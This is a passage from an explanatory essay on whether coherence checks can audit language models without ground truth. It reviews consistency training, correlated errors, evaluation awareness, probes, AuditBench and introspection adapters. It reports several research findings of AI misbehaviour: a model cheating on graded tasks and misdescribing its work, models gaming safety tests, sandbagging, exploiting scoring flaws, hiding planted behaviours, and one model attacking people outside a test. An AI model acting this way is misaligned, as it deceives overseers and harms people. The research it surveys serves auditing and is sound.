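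Choosing more accurate models may make shared errors more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or underlying architecture. The study concludes that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. It also acknowledges another possible explanation, that some wrong answers are nearly right and better models are more likely to choose them.

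A popular wrong answer can make two models look more closely related than they are. Suppose 70% of the wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option and 15% to each of two others. Two unconnected models that both get it wrong will then match about 54% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* allows for this by comparing each pair with a baseline calculated from how often the other models' wrong answers to the same questions match. The correction helps a researcher learn why two models fail together, but it doesn't make their agreement better evidence that an answer is true, because a shared wrong answer misleads an auditor whether or not the models are related.

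Other models' answers would be especially poor evidence of the invented model's cutoff. Any information they contain about it probably comes from its developer's announcement, in which case ten answers of "January" would all have the same source.

### Training models to be consistent

Passing a check is evidence of truth only if true answers pass it more often than false ones. In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were consistent. Suppose the developer now trains the model until 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones are consistent, without correcting any wrong answers. The model is still right 91% of the time, but consistency is now much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

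| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that fail the check | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that an answer is right if it passes | 94% | 92% |
| Chance that an answer is right if it fails | 66% | 68% |

A failure would be about as informative as before, but the check would now miss nearly all the errors. An auditor who didn't know about the training would see the pass rate rise from 90% to 99% and might think the model had become more accurate.

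Developers have good reasons to train models this way. A model may change a correct answer because the user hints at a different one (sycophancy), or agree to a harmful request because it is disguised. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures to ignore something irrelevant in the prompt. The model's own response to a plain prompt becomes the training target for the same prompt with a leading question or disguise added. Developers don't need to write the right answers, and the targets don't become outdated as the model changes.

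Training the model to match its earlier words reduced sycophancy as much as training it to match its earlier internal activations, and worked better against disguised requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network and to four more kinds of failure, including changes in behaviour under repeated hostile pressure. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies it to disguised requests, using only 100 harmful prompts and their disguised versions, and tests the result on 100 others.

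The danger for an audit is that the model's plain answer may be wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for consistency, writes the goal as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x,

where f is the model and g changes the prompt x in a way that shouldn't matter. A model that answers "January" to every question about its cutoff satisfies this perfectly, whatever the real date. If it used to say "May" in response to some wordings, and "May" was right, the training would remove the only sign of a mistake. The same paper mentions experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse, in models built for the purpose.

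Training a model for consistency can make it easier to check against ground truth. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, a result for one wording probably holds for the rest, so an auditor who has some correct answers needs fewer tests. But the same training can also make consistency a worse substitute for ground truth.

Auditors could keep some checks secret so that developers can't train on them, but training on one check can also raise scores on others without changing the property they were meant to measure. When Sutradhar and Roger added training that rewarded their model for acting on a false claim without citing the prompt, its scores also rose on several tests that were not part of the training. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source.

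The researchers used a check that they hadn't trained the model against. They measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's internal activations as it answered. These words surfaced about as rarely for the implanted claims as for true ones, which is some evidence that the model had stopped treating the implanted claims as false. But the check required access to the model's internals.

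### Deception and awareness of testing

People often argue that checking for coherence should expose liars. Facts are consistent with each other, so an honest speaker only has to report them. A liar has to work out what else would be true if the lie were true, and keep every later answer consistent with that. This quickly gets harder, because a hundred statements form 4,950 pairs that might conflict. If the auditor keeps asking questions, the liar should eventually contradict an earlier answer.

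The argument has some force for lies that a model makes up on the spot, since these may differ between conversations. It is weaker for lies that are easy to keep consistent. If the invented model is withholding the result of the March election, it only has to keep saying that it doesn't know. Memory is also less of a problem, since a model can reread everything it has said in a conversation, and a lie it learned in training will tend to come out the same way in every conversation. A model with an implanted belief isn't lying, so it has no lie to keep consistent.

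Recent incidents partly support the argument. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But the evidence Rein describes was in the systems' written reasoning and in computer logs, so reviewers didn't have to rely on contradictions between the systems' statements.

A smaller example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative report on a few days' work. An automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on some tasks. The model's account of its solutions was so plausible that the tester at first suspected the grader was wrong. The tester then read the code and found different numbers from the ones the model had described.

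A model may also answer differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

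A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic looks for cases where a model's internal activity connects awareness of a test to a choice the model makes. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

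Other experiments have found that telling a model about a test can change its behaviour. When peralice added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an OpenAI agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large difference, improving its performance if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if not. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so adapting to a test doesn't always make a model look better.

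This could be a particular problem for coherence audits, because their purpose is easy to guess. Few ordinary users ask the same question in ten wordings and then ask the opposite question. A model that recognised the pattern could take special care to be consistent, and its answers would then be a poor guide to what it says elsewhere. The auditor could detect this only by comparing the answers with what the model says and does in ordinary use, not just with each other.

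Such comparisons can find conflicts that questioning alone would miss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the test. In simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

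## Adding independently checked facts

In the experiments so far, people identified false but coherent statements by using knowledge that didn't come from the model. An auditor without an answer key may still be able to check a few facts independently. The number needed to make coherence evidence of truth depends on how tightly those facts are linked to everything else. In one case from computer science, the exact number is known.

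### Half the answers wrong and every check passed

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) is about testing programs without knowing the right outputs. Its best-known test is for linear functions. In the simplest version, the input is a string of n bits and the output is one bit. Strings add bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Every linear function adds up the bits at a fixed set of positions in the string. Each position is either in the set or not, so there are 2^n linear functions.

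The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks that the first two answers add up to the third. If a program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then some linear function matches it on at least 1 − ε of all inputs. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. For each linear function, let c be the share of inputs where it agrees with the program minus the share where it disagrees. The squares of all the c's add up to 1, and the program passes with probability ½ + ½ × (the sum of their cubes). Then:

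1. If the program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, the cubes add up to at least 1 − 2ε.
2. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, which is just the largest c.
3. So some linear function has a c of at least 1 − 2ε, and therefore agrees with the program on at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

The proof doesn't identify the correct function. Suppose that function adds the first two bits of a three-bit string, but the program adds all three.

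| Input | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 |

The program passes the test for every possible x and y, but half its answers are wrong, which is no better than random guessing. It computes the wrong linear function, and any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of the inputs.

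If the auditor knows that f(100) = 1, f(010) = 1 and f(001) = 0, every other value follows by addition. Each fact halves the number of candidates, from eight to four to two to one. But the auditor has to choose the facts well. The values at 100, 010 and 110 wouldn't be enough, because by linearity the first two determine the third. With 20-bit strings, twenty well-chosen values fix all 1,048,576 answers.

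The program may also make a few scattered mistakes. To correct its answer for x, the auditor can pick a random y and add the program's answers for y and x + y. The sum equals the nearest linear function's value at x with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Magniez, in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, describes taking a majority vote over many choices of y. In the table, however, the nearest linear function is the wrong one. The vote removes scattered mistakes but not consistent ones, and the same is true of asking a language model the same question many times.

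The outside information can also be a rule instead of a list of values. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), the simplest example is a program that should give the remainder when x is divided by R. A program that always answers 0 passes the linearity test, since 0 + 0 = 0. A second check therefore requires that adding 1 to x increase the remainder by 1, or return it to 0 when it would reach R. Only the correct function satisfies both rules everywhere, so a program that nearly always passes must be mostly right, even if the auditor knows none of the remainders.

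### Why a few facts aren't enough for a model

These tests work because somebody has already proved that the correct function obeys the rules. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which isn't a linear function. Its values at 100, 010 and 001 are all 0. An auditor who checked those three values and wrongly assumed linearity would conclude that the answer is always 0, and would approve a program that always gave that answer. The program would be consistent and agree with all three checked facts, but it would be wrong on four of the eight inputs.

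An auditor of a language model knows that true statements obey logic and probability theory, but these rules connect only some of the model's statements to each other.

| Yes-or-no questions | Number of questions | Consistent sets of answers | Facts needed to settle them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of a linear function on 20-bit strings | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Twenty unrelated questions | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
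| Ten unrelated questions and their opposites | 20 | 1,024 | 10 |

A yes-or-no fact can at best halve the number of consistent sets, so narrowing them to one takes at least twenty facts in each of the first two rows. Those twenty facts settle more than a million answers in the first row, but only the twenty answers that were checked in the second.

Many of the links that do exist work in only one direction. An auditor who confirms that a team won a tournament can conclude that the team survived the group stage, but confirming that it survived the group stage doesn't show whether it won.

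### One fact against three statements

The invented model's three statements are so closely linked that a single fact can show all three are false. Suppose the auditor gives the model no search tool and asks it to complete a table of election results. It enters 48,213 votes for the candidate who came fourth in March, and the auditor finds the same figure in the official count. The model could hardly have guessed that number, so it had information about the election and therefore about events after January. Unless somebody gave it the figure after training, its training data didn't end in January.

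The official count is essential here. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had remembered the figure or made it up.

A different fact might refute fewer of the statements. A training log that ran to May would refute the January cutoff. The other two statements would lose the explanation that the cutoff gave them, but they could still be true, because the model could have been trained on text about the election and retained none of it. The vote count shows only that the data extend past the election, not when they end.

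The fact also has to come from a source that wouldn't share any mistake the model has made. A news article that only repeats the developer's announcement wouldn't qualify. Warmbrand makes the same point about checking one program against another, since both may contain a mistake that programmers often make.

### What a random sample can do

Checked facts can also support statements that have no logical connection with them, by showing that the source is reliable. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions, and an auditor checks 100 of the answers, picked at random, and finds no errors. If 3% of all the answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. So without checking the answers for consistency, the auditor can be fairly confident that at least 97% of them are right.

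This works only if every answer has the same chance of being in the sample. An auditor can't draw such a sample from a set that includes questions nobody can check. For those, the auditor has to rely on results from the checkable questions and hope that they apply.

### Combining labels with a search for coherence

Canavan and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches. They trained a probe on simple, correctly labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger, while also training it to be consistent and confident on harder questions without labels. In another version, they took 128 or 256 probes and gave the most weight to those that did best on the number comparisons. They hoped that the search for coherence would find several candidate features and that the labels would help pick out truth among them.

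The combinations sometimes did better than other methods in the stress tests, but none did so reliably. One test was to spot malicious commands after seeing almost only safe ones. With the larger of two Llama models, the only method that did well on this test was a probe trained just on labeled number comparisons, which ranked safe sequences above malicious ones 87% of the time. Adding the search for coherence seems to have made the probe worse. With the smaller model, the probe trained just on number comparisons scored only 67%.

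Number comparisons help to detect malicious software, which is surprising because facts about numbers imply nothing about computer commands. The model presumably represents true and false claims in a similar way in both cases.

An older experiment shows how much a probe's training examples matter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for instance, the models accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with Bob.

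A probe that had learned Bob's errors ranked true answers above false ones 53% of the time on average, while a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers did so 87% of the time. The table shows how much of this gap other probes recovered.

| How the probe learned | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
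| Contrast-consistent search, all questions | 15% |

The two contrast-consistent probes used labels only to decide which of their two groups of answers was "true". One did much better than the other because the researchers knew in which cases the model was truthful and trained that probe only on those cases. So an auditor can help a search for coherence by supplying trusted examples, even without labelling each one. But these were small models that had learned their errors from light extra training, and a model with more practice at misleading people might be harder to probe.

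### Testing the auditor

Researchers can also use known answers to test the audit itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the copies not to admit to them. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training against confession, which produced 56 copies.

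An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a second model writes varied openings for the copy to continue as plain text. This scoring is generous, because in a real audit nobody could tell the agent which of its ten guesses was right.

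One tool changed the copies' internal activations to make them more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered copies often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. An auditor without the answers could easily have mistaken the extra confessions for progress.

The results also depended heavily on how the copies were trained. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on copies that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On copies that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only the easier copies would have made the tools look much better than they were. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

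In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used known answers to improve self-reports. They planted a behaviour in each of nearly 600 copies of the same Llama model, then trained a single adapter (a small set of added weights) to make every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models it had never been trained on. The checked facts were all about other copies, so the auditor didn't need to know anything about the model being audited.

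On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small. Its performance on less familiar models is more impressive:

- Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The adapter had seen nothing like this in training, but the researchers could identify the missing refusals from its reports in 57.8% of attempts.
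- One model had learned dozens of ways to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. It admitted to 2 of 52 when asked normally and 16 with the adapter, though it never stated the goal behind them.
- Two models were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on some tests. With the adapter, they reported something like this in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging.

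The sandbagging figures are weak evidence about any one model. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance a model is sandbagging, one report of sandbagging from the model raises that to about 19%. Further reports from the same model would add less, because they aren't independent. More generally, the adapter often made models claim behaviours they didn't have but that were in its training set.

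It also worked less well on behaviours that the original model already had when the adapter's training began. Copies described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added the behaviours afterwards. This is a problem for an outside auditor, who usually wants to know about the model as the developer released it and has no earlier version to start from.

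### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

All of these methods learn from cases where somebody knows the answer, but auditors want to use them where nobody does. One reason to expect them to carry over is that a method that works on many kinds of question has probably found something general. A probe trained on numbers could sort computer commands, and a probe trained on Alice's easy questions could often recover the truth from Bob's hard ones. If the same method failed on exactly the questions that people can't check, something would have to make the model treat those questions differently, and it isn't obvious why the model's way of representing truth should change at the limits of human knowledge.

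Burns and colleagues worried that a model trained to please graders may learn to say whatever they will accept. If the graders catch every error on the questions they can check, such a model will give the same answers to those questions as an honest one, so checking more facts of this kind cannot distinguish the two.

Suppose the last bit of the three-bit program's input is 1 for questions that nobody can check. The auditor can verify the other four answers, for inputs 000, 100, 010 and 110, and the program gets them all right. It also passes the linearity test every time, but it answers every uncheckable question wrong.

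Mallen and colleagues noticed a similar ambiguity in their experiment. A probe trained on Alice's truthful answers might find what is true or only what the model is about to say, since both fit the training examples perfectly. The researchers could tell which it had found because they had the correct answers to Bob's questions. Any experiment on transfer has to use questions like these, which are treated as uncheckable but whose answers the researchers know and withhold from the method.

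Even for planted behaviours, the evidence on how well the methods carry over is mixed. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for a smaller model on increasingly many categories of planted behaviour. With seven categories, the model correctly described new behaviours from familiar categories 64.4% of the time. On AuditBench, where the behaviours were less familiar, the rate levelled off at about 10%.

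It may be possible to detect when a model is handling a question differently from the checked ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded a model's typical activations on Alice's easy questions, then measured how much its activations on new questions differed. This measure ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's hard questions 95% of the time, without training on any examples of untruthful answers. An auditor could use it to decide which unchecked answers to distrust. In this experiment, though, a single name in the prompt triggered the errors, and the difference between a checkable question and an uncheckable one may affect the activations much less.
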